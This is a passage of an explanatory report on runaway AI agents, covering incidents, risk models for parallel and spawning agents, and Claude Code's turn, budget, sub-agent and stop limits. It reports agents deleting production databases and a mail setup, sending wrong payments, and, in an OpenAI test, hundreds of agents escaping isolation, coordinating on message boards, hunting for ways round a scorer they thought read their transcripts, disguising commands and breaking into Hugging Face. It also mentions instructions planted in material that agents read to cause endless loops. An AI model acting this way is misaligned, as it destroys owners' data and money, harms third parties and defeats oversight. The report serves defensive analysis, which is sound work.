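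The database also lists a 2026 case at DataTalks.Club, an online education community. A Claude Code agent deleted the live infrastructure, the production database and its snapshots through Terraform, a tool that can create or remove whole sets of cloud resources at once. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), the owner says he now pays 10% more for AWS.

OpenClaw agents have also caused losses with single actions. AgentRisk (2026), a public list of agent incidents, records that one sent $250,000 instead of $4 from a cryptocurrency wallet on February 14, 2026. A cap on repeated payments would not have stopped that transaction.

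In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, the agent Ash deleted its own email setup. A researcher who was not its owner had sent it a secret and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so after some pressure it offered to reset the whole account, asked for confirmation twice and went ahead. The owner had to reinstall the mail program by hand, and the message was still in the online mailbox. Someone could have objected at any of the many turns Ash took to reach this decision, but its owner was not part of the conversation.

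### Loops that outsiders start

The nine-day exchange between Ash and Flux began with a request from someone who owned neither agent. Shapira and colleagues point out that anyone allowed to write to an agent can therefore spend its owner's money. In the same trial, agents carried out most requests from strangers as long as they did not look harmful. Another researcher sent an agent ordinary emails with large attachments until its mail server filled up and stopped working. The agent did not warn its owner that storage was running out.

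Outsiders can also cause loops by planting instructions in material that an agent reads. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which such instructions led to endless action loops with a success rate above 80%. Those agents were built on older models, and a newer model or a scaffold with a working turn limit may respond very differently. The figure also covers only deliberate attacks, so it doesn't show how often agents loop by accident.

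The cost to the owner depends on what the agent is allowed to do, as in an accidental loop. If the agent can only read and answer messages, an attacker can waste tokens and perhaps block other users. If it can rent servers, as the DN42 agent could, an outsider who keeps it busy can cause much larger charges. DN42 members tried to stop that agent by confusing it, but every message it processed probably added a little to the bill.

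The security company Forcepoint warned in September 2026 that attackers who steal a company's credentials can run large workloads at the company's expense, according to TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*. This theft of computing power does not require an agent to loop. Forcepoint, which sells security products, also says that a badly configured automation can cause the same kind of bill without an attacker, and that existing security tools are unlikely to detect either. One reason, according to its researcher Jyotika Singh, is that security teams rarely look at cloud bills and finance teams rarely look at how the agents work.

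## How do speed and parallelism multiply one misjudgment?

The damage from a mistaken decision depends partly on how often agents carry it out before somebody stops them. A simple model multiplies three quantities:

wrong actions = number of agents × actions per minute × exposure time in minutes

Exposure time runs from the first wrong action until people notice and stop the agents. An agent that acts six times a minute and is stopped after ten minutes takes 60 wrong actions, and a hundred such agents take 6,000.

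Because reaction time and the number of agents multiply, reacting in one minute instead of ten prevents as many actions as running ten agents instead of a hundred. But reacting that fast requires constant attention. If an owner checks once an hour and faults start at random times, a fault lasts half an hour on average before the owner sees it. In that time, a hundred agents take 18,000 actions.

Delay matters even more if the agents are starting other agents. One agent might become two, then four, with the number doubling every two minutes. At six actions a minute each, they take 372 actions in the first ten minutes and 12,276 in the first twenty, so doubling the delay multiplies the number of actions by 33.

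### Where the product misleads

The product overstates the harm when repeats have no further effect. A hundred agents that delete the same folder by name destroy it only once. Quotas also limit the number of actions: if a service allows the owner's account 60 requests a minute, a hundred agents can together complete at most 600 in ten minutes. The formula counts every action during the exposure time as wrong, so it overstates the harm if agents do useful work in between.

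The product understates the harm when a single action can do serious damage. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did it with one call in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to realistically intervene. One action can also start many others, as when an agent runs a script that launches a thousand programs. Some harm also continues after the agents stop. The servers that the DN42 agent created would have kept adding to the bill until someone shut them down.

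Each repeat may also do more damage than the last, as happened to a trading firm more than a decade before language models had access to bank accounts.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital bought and sold shares nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

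Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An old feature of the router counted the shares already traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old feature. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old feature, so on August 1 the eighth server ran the old feature without its counter.

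The server then kept sending orders without checking whether it had already filled them. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. Qwen3-8B repeated its calls for a similar reason when Chen and colleagues deleted the record of its latest action.

Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, roughly 89,000 a minute. A hundred agents at six actions a minute would need almost five days to take that many actions. The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 companies and left Knight with billions of dollars in unwanted positions. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of trading. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading, so its earlier trades probably made the later ones more expensive.

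Knight had warnings before the first bad trade. Between 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the router and an error involving the old feature. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them as they arrived.

When trading started, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. No automatic control enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Technicians looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old feature too.

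Knight's staff noticed a problem soon after the market opened and spent most of the 45 minutes trying to find the cause. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trades even before anyone knew the cause, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when test data got into live trading, and the SEC found that it had responded only with changes aimed at that fault. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2013).

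No language model was involved at Knight. The router followed its code exactly, while an agent may change course at any turn, for better or worse. The case is still useful evidence about agents because the number of actions, their speed and the slow human response would have had the same effect whatever caused the first wrong order. A regulator also investigated it, so its figures are more reliable than most of those for runaway agents.

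### Ten errors or a thousand

All of Knight's bad trades came from one fault. A thousand agents could make separate mistakes or all make the same one, and the two cases differ greatly even if the average number of mistakes is the same.

Say a company has 1,000 agents, each deciding one refund claim, and each agent has a 1% chance of misreading the refund rules. If the errors are independent, about ten agents get it wrong, and more than 20 errors would occur less than once in 500 runs. Now say all the agents run on the same model, and there is a 1% chance that the model misreads an ambiguous sentence in the rules, in which case every agent does. On average, 99 runs out of 100 would then have no errors, and all 1,000 decisions would be wrong in the other one.

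Independent errors and a shared misreading both produce ten errors on average across the thousand agents. A company that can correct ten refunds but not a thousand should worry much more about the shared misreading. But if a single error is enough to cause serious harm, independent errors are worse, because at least one of the thousand agents will almost certainly make one, whereas with a shared misreading the chance of any error is only 1%.

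Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a modest correlation between their errors matters when there are many agents. If the errors of any two of the thousand agents have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the number of errors, which measures how far that number typically is from ten, rises from about 3 to about 32.

Agents are prone to making the same mistake because they often run the same model with the same standing instructions, and they may rely on the same faulty tool. A parent agent that misunderstands the job can also pass its mistake to every sub-agent in the task description. Shared errors make checking less useful. If two agents each misread the rules independently 1% of the time, both misread them in one case in 10,000. But if the checker shares the first agent's misreading, it will approve the mistake.

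### What happens to errors in teams of agents

The most widely quoted measurement of how errors grow comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). According to its abstract, teams without central checking tend to spread errors more than teams with it. The study tested single agents and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and giving single agents and teams equal computing budgets. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers. In another, a coordinating agent reviewed the others' work. In the third, the agents debated, and the fourth combined a coordinator with direct contact between agents.

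Kim and colleagues report that teams whose agents worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a coordinator amplified them by 4.4. These figures do not mean the teams failed 17 or 4 times as often.

| Arrangement | Error amplification in the logs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Agents that work apart | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Agents that debate | 7.8 | 47.7% |
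| Agents under a coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Coordinator plus direct contact | 5.1 | 45.2% |

A single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so no team could have failed twice as often. The agents that worked apart failed 63%, about 1.2 times as many, and Kim and colleagues put the rise in failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The larger numbers estimate, from the tokens in the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The paper records no coordination failures for agents that work apart, so the 17.2 is hard to interpret.

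The amplification figure also predicts results poorly. The debating agents had the second-highest figure but solved the most tasks. In the researchers' statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect on success once they had accounted for the other measures of coordination. The researchers call agents that don't communicate "independent", but these agents can still all make the same mistake if they share a model.

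A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) limits how much the failure rate can rise when *n* agents divide a job and make errors independently. If any one uncaught error makes the job fail, the job is at most *n* times as likely to fail as a single agent. With four agents and a 1% error rate each, the job fails 3.9% of the time, or about 1% if a coordinator catches three-quarters of the errors. The paper cites the 17.2 and 4.4 figures alongside its theorem, but Kim and colleagues' main teams had at most four agents, so the theorem would rule out a failure rate 17 times higher. This is another sign that the two works measure different things.

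When agents talk to one another, their errors become correlated. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement in one agent's instructions and counted how many other agents adopted it. In frameworks that pass work along a chain, such as LangChain and MetaGPT, the error moved from one agent to the next.

An error can spread faster when agents hear from several others at once, because each repetition gives an agent another chance to believe it. If one message persuades an agent 20% of the time and each message acts independently, five messages persuade it 67% of the time. One agent's error can become the whole team's even if the model they share has no fault. Xie and colleagues planted their error deliberately, so their experiment shows how errors spread but not how often they arise.

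### A rare harm in a growing tree

When agents can start other agents, the number of chances for something to go wrong is uncertain. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) calculates how this affects the total risk. It counts only agents with permission to act on real systems, and assumes that agents working in an isolated copy can't cause the harm in question.

The important measure is the reproduction number of authority, which counts only new agents that receive authority. If an agent starts three helpers on average, this reproduction number is still below one when fewer than a third of them receive authority.

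Let *p* be the chance that any one agent with authority causes serious harm, and let *R* be the reproduction number. Wang assumes that agents act independently, and in the numerical examples the number of new agents follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts. For the tree to stay harmless, the first agent must do no harm, and neither must the tree below each agent it starts. The probability *h* that nothing goes wrong anywhere therefore satisfies

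*h* = (1 − *p*) × e^(*R*(*h* − 1))

If each agent has a 0.5% chance of causing harm, Wang reports a total risk of 1.2% at a reproduction number of 0.6, 9.7% at 1 and 51.9% at 1.4. For a much safer agent, with a 0.01% chance of harm, the same equation gives the following risks.

| Reproduction number | 5 levels below the first agent | 10 levels | 20 levels | No depth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
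| 1 | 0.06% | 0.11% | 0.21% | 1.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 39% | 58% |

When *R* is below one, the total risk is roughly *p*/(1 − *R*), the risk of one agent times the expected number of agents. Making each agent ten times safer therefore makes the whole tree about ten times safer.

When each agent spawns an average of exactly one sub-agent, the total risk is roughly the square root of 2*p, where p is the risk from a single agent. Most trees stay small, but the few that grow very large contribute most of the risk. Each agent would have to become four times safer to halve the total.

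When the reproduction number is above one, some trees never stop growing. Each of these has endless chances for harm, so harm is eventually certain, however careful each agent is. The total risk therefore can't fall below the probability that a tree grows forever, which is 58% at a reproduction number of 1.5. In Wang's example at 1.4, making each agent 500 times safer reduces the total risk only from 51.9% to 51.1%.

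A real tree can't be endless, because money and computers run out, and the table shows how much that helps. With five levels and a fan-out of 1.5, the total risk is about 0.2%, and it falls in proportion if the agents become safer. But a depth limit of five is not enough by itself when the fan-out is large. The full OpenClaw tree described earlier would have 3,906 agents with authority if every agent in it had authority. If each had a 0.01% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one would do so is 32%.

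Shared errors set another minimum on the total risk. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that all the agents share a harmful defect. At a reproduction number of 0.9, this chance doubles the total risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, and making the individual agents safer in other ways cannot reduce it below 0.1%.

The 0.01% must also apply to the agents that receive authority. Wang gives an example in which half the branches are harmless and the other half are twice as risky as the average. If a parent agent requests authority mostly for the difficult branches, nearly all the agents that receive it are the riskier kind. A test of typical agents would then understate the risk by about half.

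These results are theoretical, and Wang's numerical studies use synthetic data. Wang says that they do not estimate safety in deployed systems and that real agents may violate the model's assumptions, so the 58% figure is not a forecast. Wang discloses that OpenAI's Codex helped develop the proofs, but the equation follows from long-established mathematics of branching populations and is easy to check. The useful result is that making individual agents safer is a good defence if there is a limit on how far authority can multiply, but a poor one otherwise.

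### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI, rather than other agents, had launched for ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

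The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages. On July 8, an agent began leaving messages there for the others. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts.

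By the end of July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems on July 11–13. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were pursuing a goal, not stuck in a runaway loop. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, but they kept trying to get a passing score. They tried new approaches, shared what they learned and divided the work among themselves. A check for repeated tool calls would probably have found little wrong, while a limit on the length of each run would have restricted the agents whatever they were trying to do.

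A mistake shared by the agents helped cause the attack. They had quickly worked out how to produce the answer that would pass their tasks, but they believed the scoring program would also read their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained answer. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Agents told newcomers about the supposed check on the message board, and hundreds looked for ways around it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search, mainly as an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

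Hugging Face at first believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to its account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues' explanation is better supported because they had access to the agents' reasoning. However, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts, and they warn that these analysis agents were often unreliable.

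The number of agents mattered because an approach that rarely works is likely to succeed somewhere if enough agents try it. If each of 700 agents had an independent 0.5% chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one would succeed is 97%. The message board made each agent's discovery available to all the others. One agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet, and posted them for the rest to use.

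The number of actions, however, is a poor measure of the harm. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, which is fewer than three a minute. The simple model predicts 4,200 a minute for 700 agents each taking six actions a minute. The recovered count is lower because the agents did not all attack at once, much of their effort went into messages and other projects, and Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered. Most of those actions also failed, as Fortune (2026) reports from Hugging Face's account, but the few that worked were enough to cause the harm.

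### How long people take to notice and stop agents

Hugging Face detected the attack and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Many agents' runs had also ended early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until July 19, six days after the attack ended.

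OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. The table is based on OpenAI's report, except for the July 16 entry, which comes from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and the agents' activity on July 19, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
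| May 26 | Reached the internet through the package server | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and getting online around this time |
| June 26–27 | Took control of the package server | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8–9 | Set up new message boards and got online again | OpenAI did not notice |
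| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and ended the attack |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI contacted it without knowing that its own agents were responsible |
| July 19–20 | Found a weakness in a machine beneath their test environment | OpenAI noticed, linked the events and began containment |

OpenAI's detection came eleven days after the first messages of July 8. On June 27, however, the alert worked, and people traced the activity to the right test within about a day. The delay after that came because they judged that the test could continue. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the improvised message board or what it meant, although another team had seen one in May. Stopping the June test might not have prevented the July attack, which involved a new round of testing,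 but it could have prompted OpenAI to look harder before starting that round.

Exposure time therefore continues after an alarm goes off. Someone has to read the alarm, understand it, decide to act and have a working way to stop the agents. A faster alarm would have helped little at Knight or OpenAI. Knight's staff did not read their emails for an hour and a half, and after the market opened they tried to repair the router while it was still trading. OpenAI's staff read the alert but misjudged how serious it was.

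Delays vary just as much in smaller incidents. The Cursor user came back after about ten minutes, the DN42 agent ran for about a day, and Albergotti learned of his loop only from the charges. People rarely write about an agent they stopped after thirty seconds, so the typical delay is probably shorter than these examples suggest.

The amount of evidence can cause delay too. At ten seconds per message, a person would need nearly five working weeks to read all 70,000 messages. Agents may also leave misleading records. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised the command it was running, although only on a small scale.

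Hugging Face used AI to deal with the volume. It says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that language models sorting its security alerts first alerted it to the attack, and that AI agents then helped reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. Even so, the attackers gained administrator access to its server clusters in under 13 hours, by Willison's timeline, while ending the attack took two days. OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have recognized the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it made that assessment after the event, and those guardrails were not running during the test.

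## Which limits stop a runaway agent, and where do they fail?

An automatic limit can end a runaway before anyone notices it. Each limit counts one thing, such as turns, minutes, dollars or running agents. A runaway can continue if it adds little to that count or if something resets it.

### Turns, time and money

The simplest limit is a cap on turns. Because the model rereads its context on every turn, lowering the cap reduces the worst-case cost more than proportionally. The earlier 200-turn run, which cost about $160 without caching, would have cost about $10 with a 50-turn cap. However, that cap would also end useful jobs that need more than 50 turns.

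Claude Code lets an owner cap the number of turns a sub-agent can take. According to Anthropic, Claude Code marks a sub-agent's output as partial when it reaches the cap, and the main agent can resume the sub-agent in a new run. This saves unfinished work, but the cap then applies to each run rather than to the whole task. If each run gets a fresh count of 20 turns, a sub-agent resumed five times can take 120 turns.

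A timeout limits elapsed time, so it also catches a single step that hangs. Whether it stops anything depends on what the scaffold does next. When a shell command exceeds its timeout, Claude Code moves it to the background, according to the program's changelog (Anthropic, 2026). The agent can then continue, but the command keeps running. Since November 4, Claude Code has also moved commands run by background sub-agents to the background after three minutes, so that the provider's cached copy of the context doesn't expire during the wait. If a model's answer produces nothing for five minutes, another timeout aborts the request, and Claude Code sends it again.

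Only a deadline for the whole job, including retries and background commands, limits how long a runaway agent can run. Even a short deadline would not have stopped PocketOS's agent from deleting the company's database, which took nine seconds.

A spending budget works best against loops that mostly waste tokens, but it can fail because the scaffold usually has to estimate the cost. Claude Code's option to set a maximum budget in dollars relies on such estimates. Until August 21, Anthropic omitted from them a 10% surcharge that some customers pay to keep processing in the United States. For those customers, a run estimated at $100 actually cost $110.

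Requests already under way can also push spending past a budget. Suppose 20 agents share a budget, and each has just sent a request with a 200,000-token context that costs 80 cents. If the scaffold checks the budget only after each answer, the total can exceed it by $16. To prevent this, the scaffold can reserve the cost before it sends a request. A token budget also leaves out other costs, such as the cloud servers that made up most of the DN42 agent's bill.

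Some usage limits only pause an agent, so they slow a runaway loop without capping its total usage. Since August 17, Claude Code has by default continued a session automatically when the user's subscription limit resets, though users can turn this off. Anthropic (2026) had added a similar option to the desktop app the week before, as a checkbox that did not cover the weekly limit. Automatic continuation helps someone whose long job stops overnight, but it also lets a loop that has used up one allowance start on the next.

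On October 31, Anthropic began letting organizations set a monthly budget for a group of developers, on top of each member's own limit. This caps the group's total spending, but without individual limits, one developer's loop could use up the whole budget.

A spending alert doesn't stop an agent the way a hard limit does. Suppose an agent that spends $30 an hour reaches $100 just as its owner goes to bed. A hard limit of $100 would end the loop at about that amount. With only an alert, the agent will have spent $340 when the owner wakes up eight hours later. In August, Claude Code began to show how many times each scheduled loop had run and how many tokens it had used, which helps users spot runaways only if they check. Before Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss, its staff received 97 automated emails about the error and didn't act on them.

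### Repeated calls and failing tools

A repetition detector compares an agent's recent tool calls and might end the run after five identical calls in a row. The scaffold can keep its record of these calls outside the model's context, so the detector still works after a summary has removed the earlier calls.

It is hard to define what counts as repetition. A detector that compares only the calls stops an agent that checks once a minute whether a long computation has finished. If it also requires identical results, it can miss a loop because the output contains a timestamp. The library agent with the broken search changed its wording each turn, so a detector that looked for identical calls in a row would miss it. One that counted empty results would catch it by the third search, but it would also stop an agent that was correctly establishing that a page does not exist.

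A detector can respond to a loop by ending the run or by adding a message telling the model that it is repeating itself. If the alarm is false, ending the run stops an agent that was making progress. A message does little harm in that case, but the model may ignore it. A scaffold can combine the two by sending a message at the third repeat and ending the run at the sixth.

A circuit breaker monitors the tool rather than the agent. It counts failed requests to a service and, after a set number, rejects further requests without contacting the service. After a pause, it lets one trial request through. If the trial succeeds, normal traffic resumes. If it fails, the pause starts again. In the earlier example of layered retries, the library agent could send 320 requests to a search service that is down. With a breaker that opens after five failures, the service receives five requests and then an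 occasional trial.

The breaker blocks requests to the tool, but the agent keeps running. The model can keep calling the tool, and each turn still costs money even though the scaffold rejects the call. The model may also reach the same service another way, such as through a shell command. An agent that uses 20 copies of the tool, each with its own breaker, can cause 100 failures before all the breakers open. A breaker also stays closed when a fault looks like success, as when the search service returns an empty list instead of an error.

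Circuit breakers suit failures that are easy to recognize. Only about a third of the organizations in Cognizant's survey had one for agents that repeat themselves.

### A limit on each agent does not limit the tree

Suppose each of the 31 agents in the county library job has a cap of twenty turns and a budget of $2. Together they can take 620 turns and spend $62 without any agent exceeding its limits. The owner who set the $2 budget probably expected the whole job to cost about $2.

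To limit the whole tree of agents, either all the agents must share one count, or each parent must divide its budget among its sub-agents instead of copying it to them. For example, a main agent with $20 might keep $5 and give $3 to each of its five sub-agents, which must then pay for their own helpers out of that $3. The total cannot exceed $20, however many levels follow. But the parent must guess how much each part will need, so one sub-agent may run out of money while another has plenty left. A shared count avoids the guess, but a single branch can use up the whole limit.

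A depth cap doesn't limit how many agents each level can contain, as OpenClaw's default limits showed. A cap on agents running at once limits only how fast new ones start, because each agent that finishes makes room for another. Only a cap on the total number of agents started limits the whole job, but it is also the cap most likely to interrupt useful work.

Anthropic documents several gaps in Claude Code's cap of 20 sub-agents at once. If the model tries to start a 21st, the program returns an error with an instruction not to retry, though a later attempt will succeed once another sub-agent has finished. Sessions with a feature called "ultracode" active are exempt. Resuming a finished sub-agent takes a place even if none is free, so the number running can exceed 20. Owners can raise the cap to any whole number.

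Workflows, a feature that can coordinate hundreds of agents, have separate limits. Users can choose roughly how many agents a workflow should have, and since July 24 the default has been to aim for fewer than 15. Anthropic describes this setting as advisory. The model normally takes it into account when planning the workflow, but no code enforces it.

### How Claude Code's limits changed in 2026

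Agent developers have to choose limits that stop runaways without interrupting long jobs, and Anthropic changed its limits several times in 2026. The table lists the main changes.

| Date in 2026 | Change in Claude Code | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| By May 16 | A turn ends after eight consecutive blocks by stop hooks | |
| June 10 | Sub-agents can start sub-agents, up to five levels deep | The cap prevents runaway trees |
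| July 17 | A session can start at most 200 sub-agents | To stop runaway delegation |
| July 21 | At most 20 sub-agents run at once | One message can't start an unlimited number |
| July 21 | Sub-agents can no longer start others by default | |
| July 24 | Sub-agents can start others again, to three levels | |
| August 7 | The cap of 200 per session is gone | Long sessions no longer refuse new sub-agents |

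A hook is a script that the owner sets Claude Code to run at a particular moment. A stop hook runs when the agent is about to finish and can block it from finishing. For example, an owner can use one to require that all tests pass first. If one of the tests can never pass, the hook blocks every attempt to finish and keeps the agent running without end.

The cap that Matins (2026) reported in May ends the turn with a warning after eight consecutive blocks, a number the owner can change. It doesn't limit how much work the agent does between blocks. It also lets a turn end while the tests still fail, so the owner can't rely on the hook to guarantee that they pass.

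The limits on sub-agents changed more often. In June, Claude Code began to let sub-agents start their own, up to five levels deep. Anthropic described this cap in *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026) as a way "to prevent runaway concurrent trees", but a depth cap alone cannot do that. On July 7, Anthropic also reported that agents had become less likely to pass their entire task to another sub-agent, which is a change in behaviour rather than a limit.

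Ten days later, Claude Code added default caps of 200 sub-agents per session and, to stop runaway search loops, 200 web searches per session. The owner could change both caps, and clearing the conversation reset the sub-agent count. Within a week, Claude Code had also capped the number of sub-agents running at once and changed the nesting limit from five levels to one and then to three.

The cap of 200 sub-agents lasted three weeks. According to Anthropic, removing it meant that long-running sessions would no longer refuse new sub-agents. The cap could stop a runaway, but it could also interrupt ordinary work, because it counted sub-agents the same way in both cases. For example, a runaway that starts 20 sub-agents a minute would have reached the cap in ten minutes, while a developer who started 40 a day in one long session would have reached it on the fifth day.

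The caps on depth and on the number of agents running at once remained. They slow a runaway, but neither stops it, so the owner needs another limit, such as a budget.

The changelog gives no figures for how often sessions reached the cap or how many of those were runaways, so it is hard to judge whether removing the cap was a mistake. Another possible design would have been to reset the count whenever a person sends a message. Developers who return every day would never reach 200, while an unattended loop would. Anyone running an unattended job that needs more than 200 sub-agents would still have to set a higher cap in advance.

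Claude Code already uses that design in its "goal" feature, which keeps an agent working until it meets a condition the user has set. In mid-August, agents with a goal began to check every 30 minutes on background tasks they were waiting on. On August 21, Anthropic lengthened the intervals to one hour and then two, which still left about a dozen checks a day. Four days later it limited idle sessions to three checks per goal, with three more after each new message from the user, so the checks could no longer continue indefinitely without the user.

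Similarly, a session in the desktop app can send only a certain number of messages to the user's other sessions before it has to wait for the user to type something. This limit would end an exchange like the nine-day conversation between Ash and Flux. On November 9, Anthropic raised the number from 10 to 20, so this limit, too, now allows longer unattended work.

Claude Code can repeat a task at intervals that the model chooses. Until November 6, the program scheduled another run if the model did not. It now ends the loop in that case, although users can restore the old behaviour.

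On June 22, Claude Code capped user-set retries for failed model requests at 15, and Anthropic pointed people with unattended sessions to a separate setting. On July 2, that setting began to allow 300 retries by default for temporary errors other than a lack of capacity, and it removed the limit of 15. A user can restart an attended session that stops after a few failures, but an overnight job that stops at one in the morning may lose the whole night.

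The higher number is less alarming than it sounds, because retrying a model request doesn't repeat an action in the outside world. Retries can still burden a struggling service, which would receive 6,000 extra requests if 20 agents each retried 300 times. Since August 21, the unattended setting has also stopped retries at once when an organization has reached its spending limit or run out of credit. Before that, it could wait indefinitely for the limit to reset.

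### Stopping every descendant

Stopping an agent that has started others means stopping all of them, and the order matters. Suppose the owner of the county library job stops the 25 helpers at the bottom of the tree first. Their five parents receive 25 failure reports and may start replacements. If the owner stops only the main agent, the sub-agents below it may keep working even though no agent will use their results. It is safer to block new starts first and then cancel everything in the tree, which requires the scaffold to keep a list of every agent and which one started it.

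People also need to know what each stop control does. In Claude Code, pressing Escape when a background sub-agent asks for permission denies that one action, and the sub-agent carries on. If the main agent stops a sub-agent, a later message from the main agent can start it again. If a person stops the sub-agent, Anthropic says, Claude Code refuses such messages and tells the main agent about the cancellation. When Claude Code runs without an interactive window, a background sub-agent can keep running after the agent that started it has ended.

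Ordinary programs an agent has started are harder to stop, because they can run without it. Ash's two endless scripts kept running after its turn had ended. Claude Code now preserves some programs of this kind on purpose. Since June 29, long-running commands and workflows have survived when someone stops, restarts or updates the session's process, and background agents interrupted by a restart can resume on their own. This helps someone running a ten-hour computation, but an owner who closes a session to end a runaway may not realize that part of it is still running.

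Scheduled jobs can also restart an agent after a person has stopped it. Since March, Claude Code has had a setting that stops scheduled jobs in the middle of a session. For scripts outside the scaffold, the operating system offers a stronger method, which is to place everything an agent starts in one container or process group and end the whole group at once. This doesn't stop anything the agent has started on another machine.

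The owner can also stop a tree by withdrawing the passwords and keys its agents use. The owner doesn't have to find the agents first, because they all lose access at the same time. This works only for keys the owner knows about, and the PocketOS agent used one it had found. It also doesn't stop work that needs no key, such as Ash's scripts.

Even a stop that reaches everything can leave work half done. If an agent is raising the prices of 1,000 products by 5% and its owner stops it after 400, the shop is left with a mix of old and new prices. Restarting the job from the beginning would raise the first 400 prices twice. Databases can avoid this by grouping changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. For changes across several services, the agent needs a record of which steps it has finished and a way to reverse each of them.

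Since June, when Claude Code closes a background session, it has asked any commands still running to finish before killing them, so that they can run their cleanup routines. This helps well-behaved programs but slightly lengthens the exposure time. Cleanup can also do damage. Until Anthropic changed the process in May, Claude Code would delete an agent's separate working copy by force if the normal removal failed, which could destroy unfinished work.

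### Undo, delayed deletion and approval

People have more time to notice an action if they can reverse it. Claude Code's "rewind" command can return files to an earlier state. Since July 20 it has skipped files that it would reach through links to other places, and told the user how many it skipped. This kind of undo covers files on the user's computer, but it can't recall an email or a payment.

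Services can make deletion reversible by hiding the data for a set period before erasing it. The period has to be longer than people take to notice the deletion. OpenAI took eleven days to detect its agents' activity in July, so a service that kept deleted data for only a week would have erased it by then. The method also fails if the agent's credentials let it erase the hidden data early. Backups have the same weakness when they are stored beside the original data, as PocketOS's latest backups were.

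A scaffold can require a person's approval for actions that can't be undone. This works well for one decision a day, but an active group of agents asks much more often. If 20 agents each ask once every five minutes, their owner receives 240 requests an hour, or one every 15 seconds. Nearly all of them will be harmless, so the owner starts approving them out of habit, and the approval step then delays each action without adding much judgement.

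Owners can save effort by approving several actions at once, as AutoGPT's users could by approving the next hundred steps. In Claude Code, an answer to a background sub-agent's request can cover the rest of the session, and Anthropic notes that it then applies to every agent, including the main one. Since August, some permission requests have also let users press one key to approve the action and hand later decisions to "auto mode".

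In auto mode, a second model judges whether an action is safe, so the user sees far fewer approval requests and may read the remaining ones more carefully. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since August 14, unless the user or the organization had chosen another mode. But the second model can misjudge an action, possibly for the same reasons as the agent.

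Fixed rules can catch some of the worst cases. Since June, auto mode has blocked Terraform's command for destroying infrastructure unless the user asked to destroy that specific set of resources. DataTalks.Club lost its database through Terraform. Auto mode also blocks commands that discard unsaved code unless the user asked for that.

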